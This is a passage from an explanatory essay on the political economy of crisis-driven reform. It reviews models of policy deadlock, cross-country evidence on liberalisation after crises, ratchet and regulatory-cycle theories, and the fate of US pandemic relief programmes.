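The country gains only if the crisis is short. If the groups had been equally exposed, they could have expected to waste another 40 waiting each other out, for a total of 80, and the country would have done better to stay in the trap. In Drazen and Grilli's model, inflation hurts one group more than the other, so the more exposed group tends to give in early.

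Even a beneficial crisis has losers. In the example, the group that gave in lost 45, but it would have lost only 30 under the old deadlock. If it pays through a yearly tax, it will have a strong reason to demand repeal once prices are stable, because the crisis changed what it would accept for the moment but not what it wants.

### Not knowing who will gain

People may also block a reform that would benefit most of them because they cannot tell in advance who the winners will be. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, showed that this can happen even when voters are rational, do not mind risk and know how many will gain.

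In a hypothetical electorate of 100 voters, 49 know that they will each gain 1 from a reform. Of the other 51, 2 will gain 1 and 49 will lose 1, but none knows which group they are in. Each of the 51 therefore expects an average loss of 47/51, or about 0.92, and votes no, so the reform fails by 51 votes to 49. If a government adopts it anyway, the 2 winners discover who they are and join the original 49, creating a majority of 51 to 49 for keeping the reform.

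When a government uses a crisis to force through such a reform, the results can win over voters who would have rejected it. Fernandez and Rodrik use this to explain the trade reforms of South Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Turkey. Authoritarian governments imposed these reforms against the wishes of business, which later became their strongest defender.

Opposition at the time of the crisis is therefore weak evidence that a reform will not last. But an unpopular reform must survive until its beneficiaries know who they are. If opponents can hold a repeal vote before the 2 winners find out that they have gained, the reform still loses by 51 to 49.

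A reform can also lose support after it is adopted. In another of Fernandez and Rodrik's examples, a tenth of the population is sure to gain 0.3 each. A further 20 per cent will gain 0.3 and 70 per cent will lose 0.067, but nobody in these two groups knows in advance which one they are in. On average they expect to gain 0.015, so everyone votes yes. Once people learn whether they gained or lost, 70 per cent of the population wants the old system back. Fernandez and Rodrik infer a bias towards the status quo, because voters can discover and repeal a bad reform they accepted but never learn that a reform they rejected would have been good. Some crisis reforms will therefore gain support after adoption and others will collapse, depending on how many people benefit.

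People's expectations also affect whether a reform passes. In Fernandez and Rodrik's model, workers must pay to move into the industry that the reform favours. Some will not pay if they expect the next government to bring back the old rules, so a reform that would have passed if people expected it to last may fail. Promises to compensate the losers have a similar problem, because the majority can break them once it knows it has won.

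*Resistance to Reform*, Ciccone's 2004 reply to the paper with the same main title, disputes the bias towards the status quo. Workers in his model can always stay in their old industry, so uncertainty offers them a possible gain with a limited loss. Some will therefore vote for a reform that they would have rejected had they known their own costs, and once they have paid to move, they want to keep it. In his model, uncertainty can thus produce a lasting reform that would not otherwise have passed. This weakens the explanation for deadlock, but it also suggests that a reform imposed in a crisis might last because people reorganise their working lives around it.

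### Is the crisis hypothesis a tautology?

Rodrik thinks the claim that crises cause reform is nearly trivial. He writes that reform following a crisis is "no more surprising than smoke following fire", because governments consider reform only when existing policies seem to be failing, and a crisis is an extreme case of failing policies.

Rodrik also objects that defenders of the claim can always say a crisis was not yet severe enough. Luiz Carlos Bresser Pereira, who was briefly Brazil's finance minister in 1987, used this argument to explain why the president had not backed his budget plan. He may have been right, but the argument does not help predict the next reform. Rodrik would rather know why South Korea's politicians change course at the first hint of trouble, while Brazil's have gone to the brink of hyperinflation several times before acting.

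Allan Drazen and William Easterly replied in 2001 with the more specific claim that very bad times lead to reform when merely bad times do not. This is not a tautology, because one would ordinarily expect a country with 50 per cent inflation to be in a better position a few years later than a country with 1,000 per cent. If the crisis hypothesis is right, the country with 1,000 per cent may end up with lower inflation because it was forced to act. Researchers can test this if they decide what counts as "very bad" before looking at what happened next.

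The theories differ on whether a crisis must be extreme to help break deadlock. In the simplified war of attrition, merely bad times also help. Raising k from 1 to 2 cuts the delay from 25 months to 12.5, and there is no threshold. Drazen and Grilli's trap does have a threshold, because nobody gives in until the status quo costs more than the loser's bill. The belief explanation also gives extreme crises a larger role, because extreme results are harder to blame on luck. Alesina and Drazen can get a similar effect by assuming that the harm from inflation grows faster than inflation itself.

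The reply does not answer Rodrik's question about Brazil and South Korea. The war of attrition model suggests a partial answer, which Rodrik also offers. Where income and wealth are fairly equal and the government has a record of sharing costs, people are less afraid of carrying the whole burden. G is then small, and a mild crisis is enough to break the deadlock.

Rodrik also points out that a crisis does little to determine which reform follows. Latin American governments in the 1980s and 1990s balanced their budgets, which the crisis required. They also cut tariffs and privatised companies, although he argues that their trade and industrial policies had little to do with causing the crisis. He attributes these additional reforms partly to the advice they received, above all from the World Bank. Peru had earlier gone in the opposite direction. Facing a stagnant economy and inflation above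 100 per cent, President Alan García froze prices and raised wages in 1985. Output grew by 9.5 per cent the next year, but by 1989 it was shrinking by 10.4 per cent a year and inflation had passed 2,700 per cent.

### How a crisis can block reform

Ending very high inflation benefits most people, but opening a protected market creates obvious losers. The evidence fits this difference. *Who Adjusts and When?* (Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi, 2006) finds that governments are more likely to bring down large deficits and inflation in a crisis, whereas *Policies in Hard Times* (Gokmen, Nannicini and colleagues, 2021) associates crises with slower structural reform.

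A crisis can also reduce support for reform. Galasso, in *The Role of Political Partisanship During Economic Crises*, notes that a crisis makes the status quo more harmful but also makes people less certain about their own future, which increases demand for protection of jobs and firms. In Fernandez and Rodrik's example, 49 voters are confident they would gain from a reform. If a crisis makes some of them unsure, the reform loses votes even if it would do as much good as before.

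Voters may also become more polarised, as some blame banks and others blame foreigners or the government. A divided parliament finds it harder to agree on who should pay. Alesina and Drazen cite work by Nouriel Roubini and Jeffrey Sachs, who found that industrial countries with short-lived and divided coalition governments ran larger deficits after 1973. In the model, a larger G represents greater polarisation, and doubling G doubles the delay.

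A crisis can also raise G, the disputed bill, directly, because it creates losses that somebody has to bear. If bank failures raise the monthly loss k from 1 to 5 but also raise G from 50 to 250, the expected delay is still 25 months, and the total waste is now 250. Predicting quick reform from the pain of a crisis therefore assumes that G grows by a smaller proportion than k.

In a period of fiscal hardship around 2015, Lebanon's parliament passed a law on suspicious bank transactions but could not agree on a budget. Mahmalat attributes the failure partly to this kind of quarrel, over how to distribute the costs of reform. The banking law also threatened powerful groups, but unlike the budget, it was meant to keep Lebanese banks in line with American sanctions rules.

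Finally, a good rescue can remove the pressure to reform. Nouriel Roubini and Stephen Mihm argued in *Crisis Economics* (2010) that by preventing another depression after 2008, governments weakened the political will for deeper change. Campos and Nugent complained in 2011 that no meaningful reforms had followed, even though the early response had been faster and larger than in previous crises. Congress had passed a long financial law the year before, so Campos and Nugent presumably meant structural changes such as opening up labour markets.

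Foreign aid may also delay reform by easing the pressure of a crisis. In *Inflation's Children*, Bruno and Easterly (1996) found that debt-ridden countries with low inflation received more aid and reformed less than those with high inflation. Rodrik repeats the common view that South Korea and Taiwan reformed in the 1960s largely because American aid was running out. Jeffrey Sachs, who advised the governments of Bolivia, Poland and Russia, argued that aid helps good governments survive long enough to solve their problems, but Rodrik answered that it also helps bad governments survive.

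In the simplified model, the effect of aid on delay depends largely on what the money pays for. Aid that halves the monthly loss from 1 to 0.5 doubles the expected delay from 25 months to 50. Aid that goes to whichever group gives in, and so halves G from 50 to 25, cuts the delay to 12.5 months. Timing matters too, since groups that expect aid may put off any sacrifice until it arrives.

None of this is a good argument for withholding a rescue to force reform. In the simplified model, a rescue that halves the monthly loss leaves the total loss from waiting at 50, so withholding it would bring reform sooner but leave people no better off. The case for letting a crisis run is stronger if the country would otherwise stay stuck permanently, as in Drazen and Grilli's trap, but a government can seldom know that during the crisis.

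## What cross-country data show about crises and reform

Allan Drazen and William Easterly tested their claim about very bad times using inflation data from 156 countries between 1952 and 1996. They grouped observations by inflation rate and looked at the same countries five years later. Median inflation had fallen from 628 per cent to 21 per cent in one group, but only from 72 per cent to 66 per cent in another that had started with much lower inflation.

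The first group's move below the second is more informative than the fall itself. A milder figure usually follows an extreme one, which would bring the first group down towards the second but not below it.

Drazen and Easterly found a similar crossover for the black-market premium, the gap between the official price of foreign currency and its price on the street. They found none for budget deficits, current account deficits (roughly, a country spending more abroad than it earns there) or economic growth. Extreme inflation may be an unusual kind of problem. At 628 per cent a year, prices double about every four months, and a government can end this fairly quickly if it stops printing money. A government with a large deficit can carry on for as long as somebody lends to it, and no government can order an economy to grow. Mahmalat objects that even for inflation the pattern holds almost only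 at extreme values, which most countries in the data never reached.

The test also uses better figures as evidence of reform, without checking what governments did. An earlier comparison by Bruno and Easterly has the same weakness. They found that developing countries that had stabilised after high inflation went on to run smaller budget deficits than countries that had never had high inflation. But their high-inflation group included only countries that had stabilised, so it cannot show how often high inflation leads to stabilisation. Drazen and Easterly avoid this second problem by including countries where inflation stayed high.

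Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi found that governments adjust more in a crisis, but they used a much lower threshold for what counts as one. They classed the worst quarter of their observations as crises, which meant a deficit above 4.75 per cent of GDP or inflation above about 14 per cent. Adjustment was more likely if the government had just taken office or if one party controlled both the executive and the legislature. The crisis hypothesis has fair support, at least for inflation.

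### Liberalisation after financial crises

People who hope that crises will bring reform mostly have in mind the rules for banks, trade and industry, which are harder to measure than prices. Gokmen and colleagues measured these rules with seven indices from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), each running from 0 to 1, with a higher score generally meaning a freer market. They matched the indices with crisis dates from the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff for 70 countries between 1973 and 2006. The data include 306 crises: 107 banking crises, 106 bouts of inflation of 20 per cent or more, and 93 defaults on domestic or foreign debt.

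A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead, because most countries were liberalising over this period whether or not they had a crisis. Gokmen and colleagues therefore used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a country after its crisis with the change elsewhere over the same years. Suppose a country's banking index rises from 0.50 to 0.52 after a crisis, while in countries without a crisis it rises from 0.50 to 0.57. Subtracting the second gain from the first gives an estimated effect of −0.05. The estimate is negative even though the country repealed nothing, because it liberalised less than the others.

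The method assumes that the country would have kept pace with other countries if it had not had the crisis. That would be wrong if, for example, a botched liberalisation had both stalled and caused the crisis. The team checked the five years before each crisis and found that countries heading for one were mostly moving in step with the rest.

The post-crisis period covers the year a crisis began and the next four years. The table shows the estimated effect on each index over those five years. An asterisk marks an estimate that is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

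| Index | Average score | All countries | Democracies | Autocracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market for the main export crop | 0.48 | +0.012 | +0.005 | −0.014 |
| Tariffs | 0.67 | +0.004 | +0.014 | +0.012 |
| Payments for foreign trade (current account) | 0.63 | −0.040* | −0.022 | −0.072* |
| Telecommunications and electricity | 0.15 | −0.013 | −0.014 | −0.012 |
| Banking | 0.45 | −0.036* | −0.019 | −0.077* |
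| Securities markets | 0.48 | −0.021 | −0.004 | −0.064* |
| Movement of capital across borders | 0.58 | −0.050* | −0.028 | −0.080* |

No index rose significantly after a crisis. Across all countries, three indices fell significantly, by 6 to 9 per cent of the average score. In autocracies, the same three fell by 11 to 17 per cent. Sharp drops in the financial indices also became more likely after a crisis, so some governments moved backwards rather than just falling behind.

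For democracies, "no significant effect" could mean that crises made no difference or that the data are too noisy to tell. For banking, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.044 to +0.006, so crises may have set liberalisation back, and any boost was probably very small. For tariffs, the interval extends to about +0.04, so a modest boost remains possible.

The evidence for a difference between democracies and autocracies is weaker than the table suggests. A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that banking is the only area where the gap is clearly larger than chance would explain. The size of the reversal is also uncertain. When the team controlled for how liberalised each country had been before its crisis, the estimate for capital movements in autocracies shrank by about three-quarters, from −0.080 to −0.021. The sign stayed the same, and the team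 describes its results as robust to this change.

Gokmen and colleagues think that autocrats reverse liberalisation because they fear losing power. After a crisis, anti-government demonstrations in autocracies rose by about 70 per cent of their average, and the yearly chance of a move to democracy roughly doubled. The autocracies that survived were the ones that closed their markets, which fits the idea that rulers were buying the loyalty of protected businesses. The team could not rule out the alternative explanation that investors who expect upheaval take their money out and the government responds with capital controls. They suggest that in democracies, IMF programmes push for liberalisation while domestic political crises push against it, and the two cancel out. The evidence that political crises have this effect is thin, because the rise in government crises in democracies is not statistically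 significant.

These results and Drazen and Easterly's could both be right. Gokmen and colleagues treat inflation of 21 per cent the same as inflation of 2,000 per cent, and 56 per cent of their observations fall within five years of the start of a crisis. They therefore tested whether crises in general bring liberalisation, while Drazen and Easterly tested whether extreme inflation brings stability.

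Pitlik and Wirth (2003) separated deep crises from moderate ones in 123 countries between 1970 and 1999. Mahmalat reports that they found the most liberalisation during deep recessions, less in years without a crisis, and the least in moderate crises. This fits well with the claim that very bad times bring reform. They also found more liberalisation after high inflation, but that result is weaker than it looks because their index of economic freedom gives points for stable prices. A country that only ended its inflation would appear to have liberalised.

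### Why the studies disagree

Mahmalat and Curran (2018), in *Do Crises Induce Reform?*, reviewed 19 studies of the crisis hypothesis and found the evidence inconclusive for several of the most debated links between crises and reform. Studies of privatisation, for example, reached conflicting results. Banerjee and Munger found that a serious economic crisis had preceded every privatisation they examined in 35 developing countries. Campos and Esfahani found a downturn before about 80 per cent of the cases they studied. Roberts and Saeed, who studied 50 countries, concluded that privatisation was, if anything, more likely in prosperous times.

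Part of the disagreement may come from counting the reforms that followed a crisis without considering how common crises were. In Gokmen's data, more than half of all years fall within five years of a crisis, so more than half of reforms would follow a crisis even if the two were unrelated. The figure of 80 per cent is strong evidence of a link only if far fewer than 80 per cent of ordinary years also had a recent downturn.

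Findings about how crises affect financial reform can be fragile. In a 2005 study using data on 35 countries from 1973 to 1996, Abdul Abiad and Ashoka Mody found that balance-of-payments crises, in which a country runs short of foreign currency, sped up financial liberalisation, while banking crises set it back. Recessions and high inflation had no clear effect. The difference between the two kinds of crisis is plausible, since a country that needs foreign money has reason to please foreign investors, whereas a government with failing banks often has to take them over. When Huang reanalysed the data in 2009, allowing for shocks that hit many countries at once, several of the findings no longer held, but the quality of a country's institutions mattered. In 2012 Zandberg, de Haan and Elhorst repeated the analysis with 62 countries, and the effect of institutional quality disappeared too.

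Two larger studies contradict each other more directly. Agnello and colleagues (2015) examined 60 countries between 1980 and 2005 and found that external debt crises were the main trigger of financial and banking reforms, as reported in *What Determines the Likelihood of Structural Reforms?* Saka, Campos and colleagues (2019), who summarised their work on VoxEU, studied 94 countries between 1973 and 2015 and found that financial crises of every kind initially led governments to reverse liberalisation. The reversal was largest after sovereign debt crises.

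Mahmalat attributes much of the confusion to measurement. Of the 44 crisis measures in the 19 studies, 32 rely on fixed thresholds, which differ from study to study. Only two studies measured crises by how far conditions had worsened from an earlier level. Their indicators predicted reform in six of seven cases, which is promising but limited evidence for relative measures. The studies seemed to agree only that banking and debt crises affect financial reform. But three of the four studies behind that finding used the same reform data, and they disagreed on whether the effect was positive or negative.

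Economic crises also often bring down governments. If the next government reforms, a study that omits the change of government will attribute the reform to the crisis. Campos, Hsiao and Nugent (2010), in *Crises, What Crises?*, separated economic from political crises by measuring the latter with indicators such as revolutions and assassinations. In about 100 countries, political conditions explained trade and labour reforms better than economic crises did. Political crises made trade reform more likely, but often made labour-market reform less likely. The results varied so much between regions that the team doubted whether the regions should be pooled.

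In a 1998 study of 108 countries, Tornell put the chance of trade reform at 60 per cent when an economic and a political crisis coincided, and at 27 per cent when the economic crisis came alone. But he treated a jump in trade's share of GDP as one sign of reform. When a currency collapses, GDP measured in dollars shrinks and this share can rise without any change in the law, so some of the reforms he counted may not have happened.

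According to Gokmen and colleagues, a 2014 study by Atif Mian, Amir Sufi and Francesco Trebbi found that governing coalitions shrink after financial crises and parliaments become more fragmented, which makes gridlock more likely. Mian, Sufi and Trebbi found no effect on financial reform, but they acknowledged that most of their estimates were imprecise.

In Galasso's data for 25 rich countries between 1975 and 2008, governments privatised less and regulated finance more during crises, with no clear change in labour or product markets. Parties also departed from their usual positions, as right-wing governments tightened financial regulation and left-wing ones privatised, so the party in office at the time of a crash is a poor guide to the reforms that will follow. Fidrmuc and Mayes, in *Crises, Reforms and Ideology*, also took account of the government's political orientation and found little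 evidence that crises bring reform in general.

*Determinants of Regulatory Reform* (Djankov, Georgieva and Ramalho, 2017) makes the best recent case for the crisis hypothesis. It covers business regulation in 189 economies from 2004 to 2016, so unlike most studies it includes the crash of 2008. Governments were more likely to reform when their public finances were in trouble, though the link was strong mainly in advanced and post-communist countries. Except for labour law reforms, the link mostly vanished when governments could borrow cheaply, which fits the idea that a good rescue removes the pressure to reform.

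Later work has not settled the dispute. Hans Pitlik, who co-authored the 2003 study that found the most liberalisation in deep recessions, surveyed the field in *The Effects of Crises on Economic Freedom and Market-oriented Reforms* (2024). He calls the idea that crises have a direct, positive effect on liberalisation overly simplistic and describes the empirical results as "diverse and inconclusive".

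### Elections after financial crises

A crisis also changes who writes the next set of rules. *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) covers 827 national elections in 20 advanced economies between 1870 and 2014. It compares the changes in votes and parliaments in the years after banking crises with those after other recessions.

Far-right parties gained the most after crises. Their vote share rose by about 30 per cent within five years, so a party with 10 per cent of the vote would typically reach 13. The far left made no comparable gains. Governing also became harder, particularly after 1945, because majorities shrank and parliaments split into more parties. The number of anti-government demonstrations almost tripled, and the number of riots doubled.

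Ordinary recessions had little or no such effect, and the political effects of very deep slumps without a financial crash were also much milder. Funke and colleagues suggest that voters see a financial crisis as an inexcusable result of policy failure and favouritism, and that bank bailouts add to their anger. Most of the political changes faded within ten years, but the increase in the number of parties in parliament did not.

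This evidence concerns votes rather than laws, so it bears on reform only indirectly. It does make the direction of reform after a banking crisis harder to predict. Voters who blame the banks may want stricter financial rules, but the parties that gain most tend to blame foreigners or minorities, and may use their influence to pursue different reforms. The evidence also suggests that governments are often weakest when public anger is greatest. One important exception is the American election of 1932, which gave Franklin Roosevelt's Democrats very large majorities in both houses of Congress.

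### When "reform" means liberalisation

Gokmen and colleagues say they use "reform" and "liberalisation" interchangeably, and most of this literature does the same in practice. In the studies Mahmalat reviewed, 23 of the 28 reform measures are indices, mostly of how lightly a country regulates some part of its economy. Governments often respond to a crash with more regulation, which changes institutions but can lower a country's score on these indices.

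If a researcher applied the seven indices to the United States in the 1930s, caps on the interest banks could pay would lower the banking score, because that index penalises interest rate controls. Federal price supports for cotton would lower the agriculture score. The Securities and Exchange Commission, founded in 1934 to police the stock market, would raise the securities score, which is higher for countries with an independent regulator. Better bank supervision would also count in the country's favour. Deposit insurance and Social Security would not affect the scores, because none of the indices covers them. Overall, the New Deal would appear as a modest reversal of reform, with gains in a few areas.

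The reversals that Gokmen and colleagues found are evidence that crises do not generally lead to freer markets, but they can therefore also be read as evidence that governments do change the rules after a crisis, often towards more control. Galasso's finding that governments regulated finance more during crises fits this reading. So does a study of 21 rich countries by Høj and co-authors (2006), in which a sharp rise in unemployment led governments to strengthen job protection and benefits for the long-term unemployed.

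Not every fall in an index is a successful reform. The score falls when a parliament restrains reckless banks, but also when an autocrat imposes capital controls to protect his allies. An index can show the direction of a change, but not whose interests it served or whether it solved the problem.

Djankov and colleagues face a similar difficulty because they define a reform as a change that makes doing business cheaper, and code a change that impedes business as a reversal. By this definition, reform peaked in 2009, with 298 changes worldwide. That count excludes the stricter bank rules that many governments were beginning to draft at the time.

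The Inter-American Development Bank's *How Do Economic Crises Affect Reforms to Fiscal Rules in Latin America?* summarises a study of 17 Latin American countries between 1990 and 2005. The study counted new rules that governments placed on their own budgets, such as limits on debt. A sovereign debt crisis made these rules much more likely, but a banking crisis did not. This result is easier to interpret than a change in a broad index because the reform addresses the problem that caused the crisis. It does not show whether governments kept to the rules.

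The period the data cover creates another bias. Most of the reform indices begin around 1970 or later, so they miss the New Deal and the founding of the postwar welfare states, and many end before the crash of 2008. They span three or four decades when governments around the world were liberalising anyway. Ideas about what a government should do were different in 1931 and 1945, so crises then may have affected institutions differently.

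Few of these studies measure whether reforms lasted. Gokmen and colleagues stop measuring four years after the crisis begins. According to the VoxEU summary, Saka and colleagues followed banking crises for about a decade and found that the reversal of liberalisation was brief. Countries began to catch up after about three years, and the difference had almost disappeared after five or six. This suggests that much post-crisis regulation is temporary, which fits the regulatory cycle, in which governments tighten rules after a crash and loosen them in the next boom.

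Even this result does not show that governments repealed the rules they made in the crisis. An index can return to its old path because a government scraps its emergency controls, or because it keeps them and liberalises something else. Suppose two countries limit bank lending after a crash. One abolishes the limit five years later, while the other keeps it and sells its state-owned banks. Their scores could be identical, although only the second country still limits lending.

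## What happens to reforms after a crisis passes

Most of the cross-country studies stop measuring within about five years of a crisis. Two opposing theories describe what happens later. In the first, government grows in a crisis and then shrinks only part of the way back, like a ratchet. In the second, the regulatory cycle, reforms last only until people feel safe again.

### The ratchet

The economists Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman published an early version of the ratchet in *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom* (1961). British government spending rose from about an eighth of national output before the First World War to about a quarter in the 1920s, and to more than a third after the Second. Peacock and Wiseman explained the rise by what they called the displacement effect. They argued that voters tolerate only so much taxation in normal times but accept far more in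 a war. By the time peace returns, voters are used to the higher taxes, and ministers find new uses for the money.

Their argument fits wars better than economic crises. A recession cuts tax revenue, and governments usually borrow to cover the gap, so voters don't get used to higher tax rates.

The economic historian Robert Higgs extended the idea to depressions in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of American government. He divided each episode into five stages: normal growth before the crisis, rapid expansion, maturity, retrenchment, and normal growth again. Because the retrenchment is incomplete, government ends up larger than its pre-crisis trend would have made it. Suppose spending is 10 per cent of output when a crisis begins and has been rising by a tenth of a point a year. On that trend, it would reach 11 per cent after ten years. If it is actually 14 per cent, the ratchet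 accounts for the extra 3 points. Growth to 11 per cent would not count as a ratchet.

The size of the lasting increase in American federal spending depends on the starting year. Spending was about 3 per cent of GDP in 1929 and about 10 per cent in 1940, after a decade of depression. It passed 40 per cent during the Second World War but fell to about 11 per cent by 1948, within three years of the peace. The increase is therefore large when measured from 1929 but very small when measured from 1940. Spending rose again only with the Korean War and the Cold War.

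Higgs would reply that spending is a poor measure and that the powers of government matter more, and his case is stronger on powers. In 1943 Congress required employers to deduct income tax from wages so that the Treasury could collect it from tens of millions of new taxpayers, and employers still do. Milton Friedman, who helped design the scheme as a Treasury economist, later wished there were some way to abolish it.

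Higgs concluded that a crisis enlarges government only when prevailing beliefs allow it, and that the experience then changes those beliefs. In the depression of the 1890s, the federal government did little because most of the people in charge thought relief was not its business. His theory is harder to test because it depends on beliefs, which are harder to measure than budgets.

In *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws*, Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) describe a database of major congressional repeals from 1877 to 2012. Tax laws were among the most likely to be repealed, and Congress often repealed wartime laws soon after the war ended. Most emergency laws may therefore be temporary, and the ratchet effect may depend on a few exceptions, such as the deduction of tax from wages.

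### The regulatory cycle

The theory of the regulatory cycle predicts that rules for banks and markets will weaken with time. Dagher (2018), in *Regulatory Cycles*, examined ten famous financial booms and busts: the British crashes of 1720 and 1825, the American crashes of 1929, 2000 and 2008, and those in Japan, Sweden, South Korea, Ireland and Spain. In nearly all of them, governments loosened rules or supervision during the boom and tightened them after the crash. The party in power usually lost office, often to one that had campaigned against the banks.

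The oldest case, Britain's Bubble Act, lasted longest. Parliament passed it in June 1720, before the crash later that summer. The act barred people from forming joint-stock companies without Parliament's permission. The South Sea Company, which had bribed members of Parliament, wanted the law to suppress rivals for investors' money. After the company's own shares collapsed, public hostility kept the law in place. Parliament repealed it in June 1825, during the next great boom, when many members had money in the new companies. A banking panic followed within months.

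Dagher also looked at regulators' resources. The number of staff at American financial agencies rose sharply during the savings and loan crisis, a wave of failures among mortgage lenders in the late 1980s. It then fell almost continuously, returning to its mid-1980s level by the mid-2000s. The budget of the Securities and Exchange Commission stopped growing in real terms just as the share boom of the late 1990s took off. The fall in staff doesn't necessarily mean weaker supervision, since an agency needs fewer people once it has finished dealing with failed lenders. In Ireland, spending on central bank staff rose throughout the boom, even as the government openly promised "light touch" regulation.

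The ten cases do not show how often crisis reforms fail, because Dagher chose them for ending in spectacular crashes. Countries that kept their rules and avoided a crash could not appear in the sample. He notes in a footnote that the United States had no financial crisis for several decades after the reforms of the 1930s, despite rapid growth. Sweden is a partial exception within the sample. It freed its banks from old restrictions in the 1980s, but supervision did not decay, corruption stayed low, and its regulatory response to the crash was milder.

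### Lobbyists or voters

John Coffee, a professor of securities law at Columbia University, attributes the cycle mainly to the industry being better organised than the public. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), a summary on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, he calls it the "Regulatory Sine Curve". A crisis allows a political entrepreneur, someone who champions reform, to pass a law despite the industry's opposition. Regulators then apply it more and more hesitantly and enforce it half-heartedly, and finally legislators cut it back. The industry keeps lobbying throughout, while the public loses interest. Even groups that normally speak for investors may side with the banks, because limits on risk can reduce lending and jobs.

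Coffee traced this pattern in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules on company accounts after a series of frauds. Ten years later, the JOBS Act exempted many newly listed companies from one of the 2002 act's most expensive requirements, an outside audit of their financial controls. Coffee (2018) wrote that American financial legislation and regulation had since moved almost entirely towards deregulation.

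A different explanation starts from voters. Almasi, Dagher and Prato (2022), in a paper also called *Regulatory Cycles*, build a model without lobbying. Banks in the model take as much risk as the law allows, because others bear the worst losses. Politicians therefore cap the share of a bank's assets that it may put into risky investments. The best cap is the bank's capital as a share of its assets, divided by the fraction of a risky investment that a recession would destroy, since the bank's capital then just covers the loss.

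Suppose capital is 10 per cent of assets. If a recession would destroy a quarter of the value of risky investments, the best cap on those investments is 40 per cent of assets (10 ÷ 0.25). If it would destroy half, the best cap is 20 per cent. Competent politicians know which is true, but voters and incompetent politicians do not. After many calm years, people believe the loss would be a quarter, and an incompetent politician sets the cap at 40 per cent. After a crash, people believe it would be half, and the cap falls to 20 per cent. Changes in public mood are therefore enough to make the cap rise and fall in a cycle.

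Elections make the swings larger. A competent politician who knows that losses will be mild wants voters to recognise her ability, but they could not tell her apart from other politicians if she set the cap at 40. She might therefore set it at 50. In a recession, the banks would then lose 12.5 per cent of their assets and be short by 2.5, a shortfall she is willing to accept. An incompetent politician, who would have to consider the worse case in which the shortfall is 15, might decide not to copy her. After a crash, a competent politician who knows that losses would be severe has the same reason to set the cap below 20.

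Almasi and colleagues argue that political polarisation makes this more likely. Where few voters have fixed loyalties, a reputation for competence wins so many votes that incompetent politicians will copy almost any policy to get it. Policy then no longer signals competence, and competent and incompetent politicians may both settle on the cap that best fits public beliefs.

Müller (2019), in *Electoral cycles in macroprudential regulation*, provides some evidence that elections affect macroprudential rules, which are limits on lending that aim to protect the financial system as a whole. Müller studied changes in these rules around 221 elections in 58 countries between 2000 and 2014. Governments and regulators were less likely to tighten limits on mortgages and consumer credit before an election if credit or the economy was booming, especially if the result was uncertain. They did not usually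 loosen the rules, but Müller found no sign that they made up for the missed tightening after the vote.

Müller also found no evidence that bank lobbying explained the pattern. This counts against Coffee's explanation, but only for rules that affect ordinary borrowers. Independent central banks, which seem to protect interest rates from election pressure, did not clearly protect these rules. Müller found a weaker pattern for broader rules, which voters are less likely to notice. For rules like those on executive pay disclosure, whose details few people outside the industry follow, lobbying is the more plausible cause.

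### What the theories imply after 2, 10 and 25 years

Neither theory comes with dates, but each implies a rough timetable.

| Years after the crisis | Ratchet | Regulatory cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Emergency spending and powers are past their peak but still far above the old trend | Legislators have passed strict new rules, and regulators are still writing the details |
| 10 | Most of the emergency measures have gone, but spending and powers remain above the old trend | A new boom is under way, enforcement is weaker and the first exemptions have passed |
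| 25 | Spending and powers are still above the old trend, and another crisis may have raised them further | Legislators have repealed or hollowed out the main rules, or a new crash has brought them back |

The cycle's timetable is less reliable because it depends on when the next boom comes. Parliament kept the Bubble Act for 105 years, and Congress kept commercial and investment banking separate for 66, but Congress began to cut back Sarbanes-Oxley after only 10. The theory allows for all these intervals, so it is little help in predicting how much of a particular reform will remain after 25 years.

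Both theories can also be right, because they concern different kinds of reform. A new pension has recipients who will defend it, and a new tax raises revenue that somebody will want to keep, whereas most people protected by a limit on bank lending will never know that it protected them. Most pandemic spending programmes disappeared, however, although this reasoning suggests that crisis spending should last longer than crisis regulation.

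### The pandemic programmes

The pandemic caused a sudden, severe recession in 2020, and American unemployment reached nearly 15 per cent in April. Federal spending rose from about 21 per cent of GDP in 2019 to about 31 per cent in 2020 and 30 per cent in 2021, then fell to about 23 per cent by 2024. More than half of the remaining increase was interest on the federal debt, which had grown partly because Congress borrowed to pay for relief. This level of spending is consistent with a small ratchet effect, but the relief programmes had mostly ended. The extra $600 a week for unemployed workers stopped in July 2020, and the $300 that later replaced it stopped in September 2021.

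The most ambitious measure was the expansion of the child tax credit. In March 2021 Congress raised it for one year from $2,000 a child to $3,600 for children under six and $3,000 for older ones. It also let the poorest families claim the full amount, for which their earnings had been too low. From July to December the government paid half of the credit in monthly instalments, which by December reached the families of more than 60 million children.

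Child poverty fell from about 12.5 per cent in 2019 to 9.7 per cent in 2020 and 5.2 per cent in 2021, the lowest on record, by a Census Bureau measure that counts tax credits and other benefits as income. Congress then let the expansion of the child tax credit lapse, and the rate rose to 12.4 per cent in 2022 and 13.7 per cent in 2023. The lapse explains only part of the rise. The bureau estimated that the 2021 rate would have been 9.2 per cent without any child tax credit, so the credit lowered it by about 4 points. A round of one-off payments to households, which also ended, was the other large influence.

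Some Democrats had expected that no Congress would dare to stop the monthly payments once families were receiving them. Discussing that kind of gamble in an autumn 2021 interview with the Niskanen Center, Eric Patashnik said that a party that can afford only short programmes should choose those whose beneficiaries are well organised, such as dental care for the elderly, and make the others as permanent as possible. Parents of young children are numerous, but they have no lobby comparable to pensioners', and six payments gave them little time to form one.

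Because the expanded child tax credit was temporary, its supporters needed both houses of Congress and the president to agree to keep it. If it had been permanent, its opponents would have needed that agreement to end it. In an evenly divided Senate, the opposition of one Democrat, Joe Manchin of West Virginia, was enough to stop the renewal. In 2025 a Republican Congress raised the permanent child tax credit to $2,200 and linked it to inflation, but the poorest families still cannot claim it in full.

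Summer food aid for children was one measure that stayed. During the pandemic, the government gave families money for groceries to replace the school meals their children were missing. In December 2022 Congress made a summer version permanent, at $40 a month for each eligible child, and it began in 2024. Thirteen states declined to take part that year. The programme was cheap and extended the existing school meals system. It will not have lasted ten years until the 2030s.

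### What keeps a reform in place

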